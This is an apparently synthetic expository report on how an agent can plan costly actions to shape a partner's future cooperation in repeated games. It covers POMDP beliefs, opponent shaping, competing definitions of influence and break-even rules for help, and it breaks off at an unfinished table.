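# Planning to influence a partner's future cooperation in repeated interaction

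## Repeated interaction with a partner whose disposition is hidden

When two agents interact repeatedly, what one does now can change how the other behaves later. An agent that takes this into account may accept an immediate loss, by helping, trusting or forgiving, because it expects more cooperation in return. Economists, psychologists, roboticists and machine-learning researchers study such decisions. In this report, the planner is the agent whose decision is at issue and the partner is the other agent, even where their interests conflict and "opponent" is the usual term in much of the literature.

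Shah and Pashea (2026) use a small investment game for computer simulations in *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*. In each round the planner holds 10 points and may invest up to 5 of them with the partner. If the partner cooperates, the planner ends the round with its 10 points plus half of what it invested. If the partner defects, the planner loses the investment. Investing all 5 points therefore leaves the planner with 12.5 or 5, while investing nothing leaves it with 10 for certain.

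Suppose the partner cooperated for eight rounds and has now defected twice. The planner can stop investing, or it can invest the full 5 points once more as a sign of goodwill and probably lose them. The generous move makes sense only if it can remove the cause of the defections. The planner's caution in earlier rounds may have made the partner less willing to cooperate. But the partner may be one that exploits anyone it can, or the defections may be due to chance, since even the friendliest partner in this game defects in one round out of twenty.

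The partner's latent state is everything that affects the partner's behaviour but that the planner cannot observe directly. It includes the partner's type, such as how much the partner cares about fairness, which the planner's actions do not change. It also includes the partner's stance, such as trust in the planner or hostility towards it, which those actions can change.

### Why a single round rewards defection

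The usual model of the conflict is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the table below, the planner's payoff comes first. The letters stand for the reward for joint cooperation (R), the temptation to defect (T), the "sucker" payoff (S), and the punishment for joint defection (P). The numbers are one common choice.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
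|---|---|---|
| Planner cooperates | R, R = 3, 3 | S, T = 0, 5 |
| Planner defects | T, S = 5, 0 | P, P = 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that any payoffs with T > R > P > S produce the dilemma. For example, if the partner cooperates, the planner gets 5 (T) by defecting and 3 (R) by cooperating. If the partner defects, the planner gets 1 (P) by defecting and 0 (S) by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases. The partner faces the same payoffs, so two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Each player needs to know only its own payoffs to reason this way, so in a single round the partner's hidden disposition doesn't affect what the planner should do.

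A partner's hidden disposition does make a difference in the trust game, where the players move one after the other. The first mover receives some money and decides how much to pass on, the experimenter triples that amount, and the second mover decides how much to give back. A second mover who cares only about money returns nothing, and a first mover who foresees this sends nothing. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) tested this prediction in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* with anonymous pairs who played once, so that neither reputation nor fear of retaliation could sustain cooperation. Each player started with $10, and 30 of the 32 first movers sent something, with an average of $5.16 across all 32, according to the page of the same title in EconPort, an online economics handbook. EconPort also reports that of the 28 second movers whose partner had sent more than a dollar, twelve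 returned a dollar or nothing and another twelve returned more than their partner had sent. People evidently differ widely in how they treat someone who has trusted them, and a first mover who could tell them apart would send money to some and not to others.

### What repetition changes

Repetition lets each player respond to what the other has done, so a player who defects now may be worse off later. Whether this is enough to support cooperation depends on how the game ends. Suppose both players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times. In round ten, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both defect. In round nine, both know that defection will follow whatever they do, so they gain nothing by cooperating and defect there too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Swistak (2025) concludes in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*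 that when both players know the length of the game, and each knows that the other knows it, the only equilibrium is the inefficient one of the single-round game.

People do not play like this. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play the game a hundred times, and they did not settle into constant defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that behaviour in long games of fixed length looks much like behaviour in games of uncertain length until the last few rounds. The induction seems weakest in its assumptions about beliefs. Each player must be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on, and must remain certain even after a run of cooperation that the theory rules out. A small doubt can undo the argument. If the planner thinks that the partner might be the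 kind of player who repays cooperation, cooperating in the early rounds can be rational, and theories of reputation start from this observation.

Most work avoids the known last round altogether. After each round the game continues with some probability γ, or else the planner multiplies a payoff by γ for every round that it lies in the future. The mathematics is the same either way, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. A policy, π, is a complete rule for choosing actions: it assigns an action to every history of play. The long-term value of a policy is the discounted sum of the payoffs r that the planner can expect from following it:

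V(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

A partner may cooperate until the planner first defects, then never cooperate again. With the payoffs in the table and γ = 0.9, permanent cooperation has a value of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, while defecting from the start yields 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a value of 14. With γ = 0.3, defecting from the start is better, with a value of about 5.4 compared with 4.3 for permanent cooperation. Swistak likewise notes that inefficient equilibria return in games of indefinite length when players discount the future heavily.

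### The partner problem as a POMDP

The comparison of 30 with 14 assumes that the planner knows how the partner will respond. Usually it does not, and the standard tool for planning under this uncertainty is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and "partially observable" means that the agent sees signs of the state but not the state itself. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) developed the POMDP for artificial intelligence from earlier work in operations research. Its running example is a robot that must find its way around an office building where many corridors look alike.

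The table below lists the parts of a POMDP for the partner problem. The last column comes from Shah and Pashea. Their simulated planner follows a theory called active inference and chooses by a criterion other than expected payoff, but its model of the partner is an ordinary POMDP.

| Part | In the partner problem | In the investment game |
|---|---|---|
| State, s | The partner's type and stance | Type: cooperator, reciprocator, exploiter or random. Stance: trusting, neutral or hostile |
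| Action, a | What the planner can do in a round | Invest 0 to 5 points |
| Observation, o | What the planner sees | The partner's cooperation or defection, and the planner's payoff |
| Transition probabilities, T(s, a, s′) | How the latent state moves between rounds, given the planner's action | A hostile partner becomes neutral with probability 0.35 after full investment and 0.18 after none. The type changes with probability 0.05, whatever the planner does |
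| Observation probabilities, O(s, a, o) | How likely each response is in each latent state | A trusting reciprocator cooperates with probability 0.90, a hostile exploiter with 0.10 |
| Reward, R(s, a) | The planner's expected payoff in the round | 10 + 0.5a if the partner cooperates, 10 − a if it defects, weighted by the chance of each |
| Belief, b(s) | The probability the planner assigns to each latent state | At the start, 1/4 for each type; 0.2 trusting, 0.6 neutral, 0.2 hostile |

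The belief has to be a full set of probabilities. It might seem enough to act on the single most likely state, but Kaelbling and colleagues point out that an agent must also take account of how unsure it is, since an agent that is lost may do best to look for a landmark first. They also note that a correctly computed belief contains everything in the history that bears on the present state. The planner can therefore forget the history and choose from the belief alone, a = π(b), and the value of a belief satisfies a recursion:

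V(b) = max over a of [ Σₛ b(s)R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′) ]

The first sum is the payoff the planner expects this round. The second is a weighted sum, over everything the planner might observe, of the value of the belief b′ it would then hold. The planning horizon is the number of rounds ahead that the planner carries this calculation. The formula treats actions that gather information and actions that change the state in the same way, which suits the partner problem because a generous move may do some of both.

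### One observation, worked through

To see how a belief moves, reduce the partner to two stances, willing and unwilling. A willing partner cooperates with probability 0.9 and an unwilling one with probability 0.3, which are the figures that Shah and Pashea assign to a trusting and a hostile reciprocator. After the two defections the planner puts only 0.4 on "willing". Now the partner cooperates. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each stance by the probability of cooperation under that stance, and then divides by the total:

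Pr(willing | cooperation) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36 / 0.54 ≈ 0.67

The estimated probability that the partner is willing rises from 0.4 to about 0.67. It goes no higher because an unwilling partner also cooperates 30% of the time.

This posterior describes the partner as it was when it responded. By the next round its stance may have changed, partly in reaction to what the planner did. Suppose that the planner made the generous move, and that after such a move a willing partner stays willing with probability 0.9 and an unwilling one becomes willing with probability 0.3 (invented figures, for illustration). The predicted belief for the next round is then

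0.67 × 0.9 + 0.33 × 0.3 ≈ 0.70

and the chance that the partner cooperates next time is 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.72. Kaelbling and colleagues fold both steps into one formula, with the change of state before the observation:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The order differs here because the partner responds based on its existing stance. They note that a model in which the observation depends on the earlier state is equally capable to theirs.

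### Predicting a partner and changing one

Now suppose the planner had held back, and that a willing partner then stays willing with probability 0.6 and an unwilling one becomes willing with probability 0.15. The predicted belief drops to 0.45 and the chance of cooperation next round to 0.57. A planner whose transition probabilities depend on its own action can compare 0.72 with 0.57 and calculate the value of the difference. A planner that only predicts has one set of transition probabilities for all its actions. If it uses the average of the two sets, it expects cooperation with probability of about 0.65 whatever it does, so it treats the generous move as an immediate loss with no later benefit. Its forecasts may be quite accurate on average, but it does not represent its own effect on the partner.

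The same gap appears in the game from the opening. Suppose the partner is a reciprocator that has turned hostile and, for simplicity, that the planner knows this. The partner will cooperate with probability 0.3, so investing 5 points leaves the planner with 7.25 on average, 2.75 less than keeping them. Under Shah and Pashea's probabilities, full investment raises the chance of cooperation in the next round to 0.47, against 0.38 after no investment (ignoring the slow drift in type). Whether that gain makes up for the lost 2.75 points depends on how many rounds remain and how heavily the planner discounts them. Within a single round, investing is better than keeping the points only if the partner cooperates with probability above two-thirds. A planner that only predicts will therefore withhold, which leaves a hostile partner hostile with probability 0.8. The planner will keep forecasting defection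 and will mostly be right, partly because it keeps withholding.

In *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange*, Hula, Montague and Dayan (2018) studied a ten-round trust game. In each round, the first mover receives 20 units and chooses how much to invest, and the second mover decides how much of the tripled investment to return. They proved that a second mover who tries to infer what kind of first mover it faces, but assumes that its returns cannot affect the first mover's choices, gains nothing from planning beyond the current round.

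Shah and Pashea stipulated their transition probabilities, and nobody has measured them in people. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) estimated theirs from 222 people who cleared a table with a robot online and rated their trust in it after each step. The person could let the robot lift an object or lift it instead. Safely moving a bottle earned 1 point and a wine glass 3, while breaking a glass lost 9. A robot that ignored trust reached for the glass first, and people with little trust in it intervened. A robot that planned with the trust model moved the three bottles first and left the glass until it estimated that trust was high enough. In tests with 201 people online and 20 beside a real robot, people intervened significantly less often with the second robot. The comparison does not quite isolate the effect of planning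 to influence trust, because the first robot did not estimate trust either. A closer control would be a robot that estimated trust but treated it as fixed, which would have had little reason to start with the bottles.

In robot learning, *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020) makes nearly the same distinction. A robot that learns the other agent's strategy can anticipate its response, and one that also learns how the strategy changes can influence it. In a hockey task, the learning robot got its opponent to aim where the robot could block best, so the same method also works for a planner that isn't trying to cooperate.

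None of these models lets the planner set the partner's stance at will. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) make this assumption explicit in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*. They extend the POMDP so that the state includes a model of the other agent, with its beliefs and preferences, and they rule out any action that alters that model directly. The partner's beliefs change only through what the partner observes. The planner therefore has to predict how a generous move will look to the partner, since a suspicious partner may see five points offered as goodwill as a lure. In general, only approximate solutions are computable, because the partner's beliefs may concern the planner's beliefs, and so on without end.

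## What counts as influencing a partner

Influence here means a change in the partner's future behaviour that the planner's action causes and that the planner takes into account when it decides. It is easy to confuse with the benefit of learning about the partner. A generous move that fails to make a suspicious partner more cooperative can still be worth making, because the planner learns from the response what sort of partner it has.

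### Four effects of one move

Suppose again that the partner has defected twice and the planner invests the full 5 points. This investment can have four effects at once. It may change the partner's stance, for example from hostile to neutral. It may change the partner's beliefs about the planner, by making the planner seem less likely to be purely selfish. It may change what the partner learns to do, because a partner that repeats whatever has paid off will cooperate more if investment tends to follow cooperation, even if it has no opinion of the planner. And it may improve the planner's own information, since a partner that keeps defecting after a full investment is more likely to be an exploiter.

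Changes in stance, belief and learning are influence, because the partner then behaves differently in later rounds. A gain in the planner's information is not. The partner carries on as it would have done, and only the planner chooses differently. (The line between stance and belief is less sharp, since trust is partly a belief about the planner.)

One way to separate influence from information gathering is to ask whether a move would still be useful if the planner already knew everything about the partner. A move made only to learn about the partner would not be. Full investment in the hostile reciprocator passes this test, because it made cooperation in the next round more likely even though the planner already knew the partner's type and stance.

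Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, show that influence through beliefs and influence through learning have the same mathematical form. The partner has an internal state η and updates it by a rule U:

ηₜ₊₁ = U(ηₜ, θ, ξₜ)

Here θ stands for the parameters of the planner's policy and ξ for what the partner observes. If J is the planner's objective, a small change in θ has the effect

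dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (dηₜ/dθ)ᵀ ∂J/∂ηₜ

The first term is the direct effect, with the partner's internal state held fixed. The second is the shaping term, which measures how much the planner's policy changes the partner's state and what that change is worth to the planner. U is Bayes' rule if η is the partner's belief, or a learning step if η is the set of weights in a neural network. η could also be a stance, if the stance changes smoothly enough to have a derivative. An action that only informs the planner doesn't change η, so its shaping term is zero.

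In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) make a similar distinction using diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. A variable has value of information if the planner could do better by observing it before deciding. The planner has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if the planner's decision affects its payoff through that variable. For example, a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions, because the posts affect the opinions, which affect the clicks.

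Everitt and colleagues define value of information only for variables that the decision does not affect. So for a single generous move, the partner's type and current stance can have value of information, but the planner can have a control incentive only over the partner's stance after the move. If the planner's best action happens to make the partner friendlier, but nothing the planner cares about depends on that, the planner has no incentive to control the partner's stance. The diagrams can show that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is.

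### Two definitions of influence

In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) call a robot's policy influential if the robot's expected cumulative reward is higher than under its initial policy and the human follows a different policy from their baseline. In their example, an autonomous car is supposed to keep a human driver at a safe speed. It merges into the driver's lane, the driver switches from aggressive to defensive driving, and the car's reward goes up. They exclude changes in human behaviour that don't raise the robot's expected reward, because people change their behaviour around robots in many ways, not all of them purposeful or meaningful.

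This definition is too narrow for a planner that has to weigh costs. Sagheb and colleagues warn that cars which repeatedly merge in front of people may make them drive more aggressively. If that leaves the car worse off, their definition excludes it, even though the car should have considered this effect before merging. The formal definition also joins its two conditions with "and" rather than "because", so both would hold if a robot gained from a better route while the human changed for an unrelated reason. The control incentive of Everitt and colleagues rules out this case by requiring the gain to come through the partner.

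The word "policy" is also ambiguous. In the formal set-up, a human policy maps the whole history of the interaction to an action, so a driver who yields three times and then refuses may have been following the same policy throughout. The examples suggest a looser reading, in which behaving differently is enough to count as a change of policy.

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure influence without asking who benefits. Their agents earn the ordinary reward of the game plus a bonus for affecting what other agents do. For one planner and one partner, the bonus in a given situation is

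D_KL[ p(partner's action | planner's action) ‖ p(partner's action) ]

The second distribution is an average of the partner's responses over all the actions the planner might have taken, weighted by how likely the planner was to take each. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution is from the second, and is zero if they are the same.

As an invented example, suppose the planner is equally likely to invest or withhold, and the partner cooperates with probability 0.8 after an investment and 0.4 after none. The partner's average probability of cooperating is then 0.6. Using natural logarithms, investing earns a bonus of about 0.09 and withholding about 0.08. An agent that makes its partner less likely to cooperate therefore earns almost the same bonus as one that makes its partner more likely to cooperate.

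In two simulated games in which a group shares a limited supply of apples, agents trained with the bonus still achieved a higher collective reward than agents trained without it. In one case, the influencing agent learned to move only when going after an apple, so others could infer from its movement that there were apples they couldn't see. But Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent may also influence another non-cooperatively, and that the result may depend on the environment and the weight of the bonus. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) also points out that the bonus does not depend on whether the effect helps either party.

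The measure also covers only the partner's action in the same step or the next one. If a gift builds trust that leads the partner to cooperate ten rounds later, that cooperation adds nothing to the score. The bonus also treats influence as an end in itself, whereas a planner gives up immediate payoff only for the sake of later payoff. The definition at the start of this section keeps the comparison with what would otherwise have happened, extends it to later rounds, and includes changes that help or hurt the planner.

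### Influence when the partner's mind is out of reach

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's "interactive POMDP" extends the POMDP so that the hidden state includes a model of the partner as well as the physical world. The model may be very simple, such as a fixed but unknown frequency for each action. It may also be "intentional", meaning that the partner is assumed to have beliefs and preferences and to act rationally on them. An intentional model consists of the partner's current belief and its "frame", which covers what the partner can do and observe, how it thinks the world works, and what it wants. They call the belief and frame together a type. In this report, only the frame is part of the type, because the planner can change the partner's belief.

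Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that an agent cannot directly alter the model of its partner, and call this the non-manipulability assumption. The transition probabilities therefore cover only the physical world. The two defend the assumption as part of what it means for agents to be autonomous, and say that it excludes "mind control".

After each round, the planner updates its own belief. It uses each possible model of the partner to predict what the partner did, and works out how the two actions together changed the world. It then considers what the partner would have observed, and revises the partner's belief as the partner would. The partner's frame stays the same throughout, so the planner may become more confident about which frame the partner has, but it can't change it.

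This leaves room for influence, because the planner can choose what the partner observes. Suppose the partner thinks that the planner is equally likely to be fair or selfish. It expects a fair planner to invest in full with probability 0.8 and a selfish one with probability 0.2, and it cooperates only if it puts at least 0.6 on "fair" (again, invented figures). After a full investment, its belief that the planner is fair becomes

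(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

and it cooperates. If the planner holds back, the belief falls to 0.2 and the partner defects. The partner's preferences, its reasoning and its threshold of 0.6 are the same in both cases. Theories of reputation study this route.

Anger fits less well, because someone who stops caring about the gains from cooperation after a provocation has changed preferences, not just beliefs. Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2017) relax the assumption for this reason in *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction*, so that one player's actions can irritate the other. Shah and Pashea's transition probabilities for hostility also don't satisfy the assumption, unless one reads them as shorthand for changes of belief that their model leaves out.

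### Why some second movers gain nothing by planning

A planner that thinks it cannot change even its partner's beliefs may have no reason to look ahead. Hula and colleagues prove a result of this kind for second movers in the trust game, which they call "trivialised planning". The theorem assumes that both players see every action, that each round starts afresh under the same rules, and that the first mover's action fully determines the situation in which the second mover chooses. It also assumes that the second mover is at "level 0", meaning that it tries to infer what the first mover is like but assumes that the first mover infers nothing about the second mover. Finally, it assumes that the second mover believes nothing it does can change the first mover's character.

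Now let the first mover invest x, and let the second mover consider returning y. The value of returning y is

Q(y) = u(x, y) + C

where u is the second mover's payoff in this round and C is everything it expects from later rounds. Later payoffs depend on later investments. By assumption the second mover thinks that those investments will be the same whatever it returns, so C does not depend on y. The best return is the one that maximises u alone, and a second mover that looks seven rounds ahead chooses exactly as one that looks no further than the current round.

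A second mover at level 0 also has no reason to plan for the sake of information. It will see the later investments whatever it returns now, and it will know the investment its payoff depends on before it has to choose. A first mover at level 0, however, learns nothing about the second mover if it invests nothing, because the second mover then has nothing to return. An early investment may therefore be worth making for the information alone.

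The theorem does not imply that the second mover will be selfish. Suppose the first mover invests all 20 units, which become 60. A second mover that cares only about money keeps all 60 in every round. But Hula and colleagues also model players who dislike ending a round ahead of the other player and subtract some multiple of their lead from their payoff. If the multiple is 1, returning y (up to 30) is worth (60 − y) − (60 − 2y) = y, so the player returns 30. It does this in both the first round and the last, without considering what the first mover will do next, so generosity alone is poor evidence of planned influence.

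The theorem depends on what the second mover believes about its partner, and that belief may be wrong. If the first mover does learn from the returns, a second mover at level 0 misses a chance to influence it. A second mover one level up assumes that the first mover draws conclusions about it. Its returns then affect later investments by changing the first mover's belief, even though the first mover's attitude to fairness never changes. In the simulations, fair-minded second movers at this level returned much more than equally fair-minded ones at level 0.

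### Four hard cases

The definitions disagree most clearly at the edges. The second column of the table uses the definition given at the start of the section.

| Case | Later change that the planner counts | Sagheb and colleagues | Jaques and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gift to someone who would have cooperated anyway | No | No | No |
| A one-off bribe | Yes | If the robot gains overall | If the next action changes |
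| A probe that only informs | No | Depends on what "policy" means | Yes |
| A threat never carried out | Yes | If the robot gains overall | Only if the threat is itself an action or message |

The gift is easy to classify in hindsight, but the planner has to decide whether to give it before seeing its effect. The friendliest partner in the investment game cooperates with probability 0.95, so a gift can raise its chance of cooperating in any one round by at most 0.05. A planner that is unsure whether it faces such a partner may reasonably give the gift, and so attempt influence without achieving any. The gift does count as influence if it makes the partner more forgiving when the planner later defects by mistake, although nobody could have seen this effect when the gift was given.

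A planner can influence a partner by changing only the situation. A bribe, for example, can make cooperation more rewarding for one round without changing what the partner wants, believes or has learned, or its stance toward the planner. The effect should end when the payments stop. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, describes something similar in traffic. A robot car at a crossing starts to back up, which makes it safer for the human driver to go first. Dragan notes that this also works as a signal.

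Probes are the most awkward case, because a useful probe has to provoke a response. In *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), a robot car trying to change lanes makes an exploratory move. A cautious driver slows down and an aggressive one may accelerate. If the robot waits instead, the driver keeps the same speed and the robot learns nothing. The move scores high on Jaques and colleagues' measure, since the driver's next action depends heavily on it. It may also meet Sagheb and colleagues' two conditions, because the driver does something different and the robot ends up better off. But the robot's gain comes from learning how the driver behaves, and it would have had no reason to make the move if it had already known. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) models the driver's preferences as fixed, so a probe can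 reveal them without altering them. That assumption is doubtful for real drivers, who may well start to drive differently after a robot has tested them several times.

When a threat works, the partner cooperates because it believes the planner would retaliate against a defection, so the planner never has to retaliate. A definition of influence based on policies can cover this case, because the planner's policy includes what it would do after a defection. A measure that compares the planner's actual moves with alternative moves can miss the influence if the threat is unstated. The record of play doesn't show whether fear of retaliation made the difference, because two players who cooperate out of fear leave the same record as two who would have cooperated without it.

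## When a costly action pays for itself

A planner that can make its partner more cooperative still has to decide whether the change is worth what the planner gives up to cause it. If the partner has only two possible stances, one formula gives the answer. The formula also shows when the planner's belief about its partner should affect the decision.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that a willing partner cooperates with probability q_W and an unwilling one with a lower probability q_U, and that each act of cooperation is worth B to the planner. If the planner does not help, a willing partner stays willing in the next round with probability λ, and an unwilling one becomes willing with probability μ. Helping costs the planner c and raises these probabilities to λ + h and μ + h.

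One act of help therefore makes the partner more likely, by h, to be willing in the next round. After that the effect fades. A partner that is willing in one round is more likely to be willing in the following round than an unwilling partner, but only by λ − μ. Two rounds from now the help still adds h(λ − μ) to the probability of willingness, three rounds from now it adds h(λ − μ)², and so on. A willing partner is worth B(q_W − q_U) more per round than an unwilling one. Discounting these gains and adding them up gives the later value of one act of help:

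γhB(q_W − q_U) × [1 + γ(λ − μ) + γ²(λ − μ)² + …] = γhB(q_W − q_U) / (1 − γ(λ − μ))

Help pays if c is below this value.

As an invented example, let B = 10, q_W = 0.9, q_U = 0.3, λ = 0.8, μ = 0.2 and h = 0.1. Help makes the partner 10 percentage points more likely to be willing next round, and so 6 percentage points more likely to cooperate. The expected gain next round is 0.6, or 0.54 after discounting at γ = 0.9. The discounted gain over all later rounds is 1.17, but it is only 0.43 if γ = 0.5. If help costs 1, a planner with γ = 0.9 should therefore give it and a planner with γ = 0.5 should not.

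The total of 1.17 assumes that the relationship has no fixed end. If it does end, or if the planner looks only a few rounds ahead, the sum stops early:

| Later rounds counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one act of help (γ = 0.9) | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.17 |

Help that lowers the helper's payoff by 1 takes at least four later rounds to make up that loss. A planner that looks fewer than four rounds ahead would not help, even if the relationship were going to last for years.

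The difference λ − μ measures how long a stance lasts. If it is zero, the partner's stance in one round does not affect the next, and help is worth only the 0.54 it gains in the following round. With λ = 0.9 and μ = 0, the same help is worth 2.84, more than five times as much. So a small but lasting improvement in the partner's stance can be worth more than a large, brief one.

Later help doesn't change the rule, because it adds the same h whatever the partner's stance is by then. If helping is worthwhile once in an open-ended relationship, it is worthwhile in every round.

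### When the belief matters

The rule doesn't depend on what the planner believes about its partner's current willingness. If the planner thinks the partner is willing with probability b, it expects the partner to be willing next round with probability bλ + (1 − b)μ if it doesn't help. Helping raises that probability by exactly h, whatever the value of b. A planner that is sure its partner is willing should therefore make the same choice as one that is sure its partner is unwilling. A better estimate of b would improve the planner's forecasts but wouldn't change what it should do.

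This holds only because help works equally well on both kinds of partner and costs the same with both. Suppose instead that help adds 0.2 to an unwilling partner's chance of becoming willing and does nothing for a willing one. With the other numbers unchanged and γ = 0.9, a single act of help is worth 2.35(1 − b). At a cost of 1, it is worthwhile only if b, the probability that the partner is willing, is below 57%. If help instead makes a willing partner more likely to stay willing and does nothing for an unwilling one, it is worth 2.35b and is worthwhile only if b is above 43%. A planner that puts b at 30% should help in the first case but not in the second, so it needs to know which kind of partner responds to help.

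A model of medical outreach by Niño-Mora and Pellitero García (2026), in *A belief-state restless bandit model for treatment adherence*, belongs to the repairing kind. A clinic decides which patients to call or visit so that they keep taking their treatment. It learns whether a patient has lapsed only by making contact, and contact gets a lapsed patient back on treatment at once. Let x be the probability that the patient has lapsed, r the value of one period of treatment, and ρ the persistence of the patient's state, which corresponds to λ − μ above. If x is at least as high as the level it would settle at without any contact, contact pays as long as its price is below

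rx / (1 − γρ)

The denominator is the same as in the break-even rule. The belief x now appears in the numerator because contacting a patient who hasn't lapsed achieves nothing. There is no extra γ because the effect is immediate.

When x is low, the break-even price falls to rx, the value of a single period. At such a low price, the clinic would contact the patient again next period anyway, and that contact would undo any lapse whether or not the clinic had made contact today. The planner's future generosity can therefore reduce the value of generosity now. With Niño-Mora and Pellitero García's illustrative values (a 30% chance of lapsing, a 20% chance of recovering unaided, r = 1 and a discount factor of 0.95), the formulas give a break-even price of 1.90 for a patient who has certainly lapsed, 1.14 at x = 0.6 and 0.20 at x = 0.2. In simulations with many patients, ranking them by this price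 was among the best policies. Ranking them by immediate benefit could do much worse when the clinic could make only a few contacts.

A large health programme in India has used the same kind of calculation. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, describe a service that sends recorded health advice to pregnant women and new mothers, many of whom stop listening. Health workers can phone only a limited number of women each week. A woman counts as engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, so here the planner can observe the state. The software sets each woman's priority to the payment for *not* calling her that would make the planner indifferent between calling and not calling, which is again a break-even price.

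In a seven-week trial with 23,003 women, calls chosen in this way reduced the decline in engagement by 32% compared with no calls. Calls made in rotation reduced it by 5%, which was not statistically significant. The direct comparison between the two ways of choosing was less conclusive (p = 0.098). A later trial with 9,000 women compared two ways of estimating the transition probabilities. Calls chosen using a model trained to predict these probabilities accurately reduced the decline by 10%, while calls chosen using a model trained to produce good calling decisions reduced it by 31%. Choosing whom to call depends on how much a call would change a woman's engagement, and a model can predict engagement well overall but still get that change wrong. However, the women had no reason to behave strategically towards the service, so these trials provide little evidence about partners who might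 hold out for more help.

### Help as a test

Helping may also be worthwhile because it reveals whether a partner is responsive. Suppose the planner cannot change whether a partner is responsive. Helping reduces the planner's reward by 1, and a responsive partner returns 3 in the next round while an unresponsive one returns nothing. If γ = 0.9 and the partner is responsive with probability p, a single act of help has an expected value of 2.7p − 1, which is positive if p is above 37%.

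But the planner sees whether the partner returned anything before it has to decide whether to help again. If the partner turns out to be responsive, each further act of help brings a net gain of 2.7 − 1 = 1.7, and helping in every round from then on is worth 1.7/(1 − 0.9) = 17. If the partner returns nothing, the planner stops and has lost 1. The first act of help is therefore worth

−1 + p(2.7 + 0.9 × 17) = 18p − 1

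which is positive if p is above 5.6%. A planner that treated each act of help as a separate bargain would reject partners with whom it should at least have tried.

The value of information is the part of this gain that comes from choosing better later. When p is below 37%, a planner that couldn't see the result would never help again, so seeing it is worth 0.9 × 17 × p = 15.3p. When p is above 37%, such a planner would always keep helping, so seeing the result is worth 9(1 − p), because the planner can then stop helping an unresponsive partner. The value of information is highest, about 5.7, when p is at the 37% threshold between helping and not helping, and falls to zero as the planner becomes certain whether the partner is responsive.

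Real partners are less predictable. Suppose that a responsive partner returns help only 80% of the time. If the partner returns the help, the planner still knows that it is responsive, but a failure no longer rules that out. By the same reasoning as before, the planner should keep helping as long as p is above about 9.5%. If p starts at 50%, one failure lowers it to 17% and the planner should help again, but a second lowers it to 4% and the planner should stop. If p starts at 20%, the planner should stop after the first failure. How many chances to give a partner depends on how likely it seemed to be responsive at the start and how much a good relationship would be worth.

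People don't seem to work out the value of information in this way. Ma, Sanfey and Ma (2020), in *The social cost of gathering information for trust decisions*, gave 37 participants €6 per trial, which they could keep or invest in a trustee. The trustee would receive four times the amount and either split it equally or keep it all. Before deciding, participants could turn over up to 25 tiles, each showing whether the trustee had repaid an earlier investor. On some trials each tile cost 5 cents. On some, participants were told that the trustee would learn how many tiles they had turned. (In fact a computer generated the trustees.)

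Participants turned fewer tiles when tiles cost money. When tiles were free, they turned fewer if they thought the trustee would find out. Their most common belief was that more checking would make the trustee less likely to reciprocate. If they were right, a test can damage the goodwill it is meant to measure, and the planner should consider that damage when deciding whether to test.

The model that best fitted their choices was a rule of thumb in which people turn tiles until their uncertainty about the trustee falls below a tolerable level. Models that calculated the expected benefit of each further tile fitted less well. The rule of thumb is much easier to apply, but it can keep someone turning tiles when the answer would no longer change their decision. If a trustee clearly repays more often than not, for example, the decision may be the same whether the true rate is 80% or 95%.

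### The investment game, calculated

In the investment game of Shah and Pashea, both the cost of generosity and its effect depend on the partner's hidden state. An investment of a points gains 0.5a if the partner cooperates and loses a if it defects. If the partner cooperates with probability q, the investment therefore changes the planner's expected payoff in that round by

0.5aq − a(1 − q) = a(1.5q − 1)

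The table gives the probability of cooperation for each type and stance. The figure in brackets is what full investment gains or loses in the same round, compared with investing nothing.

| Type | Trusting | Neutral | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 0.95 (+2.125) | 0.80 (+1.00) | 0.55 (−0.875) |
| Reciprocator | 0.90 (+1.75) | 0.70 (+0.25) | 0.30 (−2.75) |
| Exploiter | 0.70 (+0.25) | 0.35 (−2.375) | 0.10 (−4.25) |
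| Random | 0.60 (−0.50) | 0.50 (−1.25) | 0.35 (−2.375) |

The partner's next stance depends on its present stance and on the investment, in the same way for all four types:

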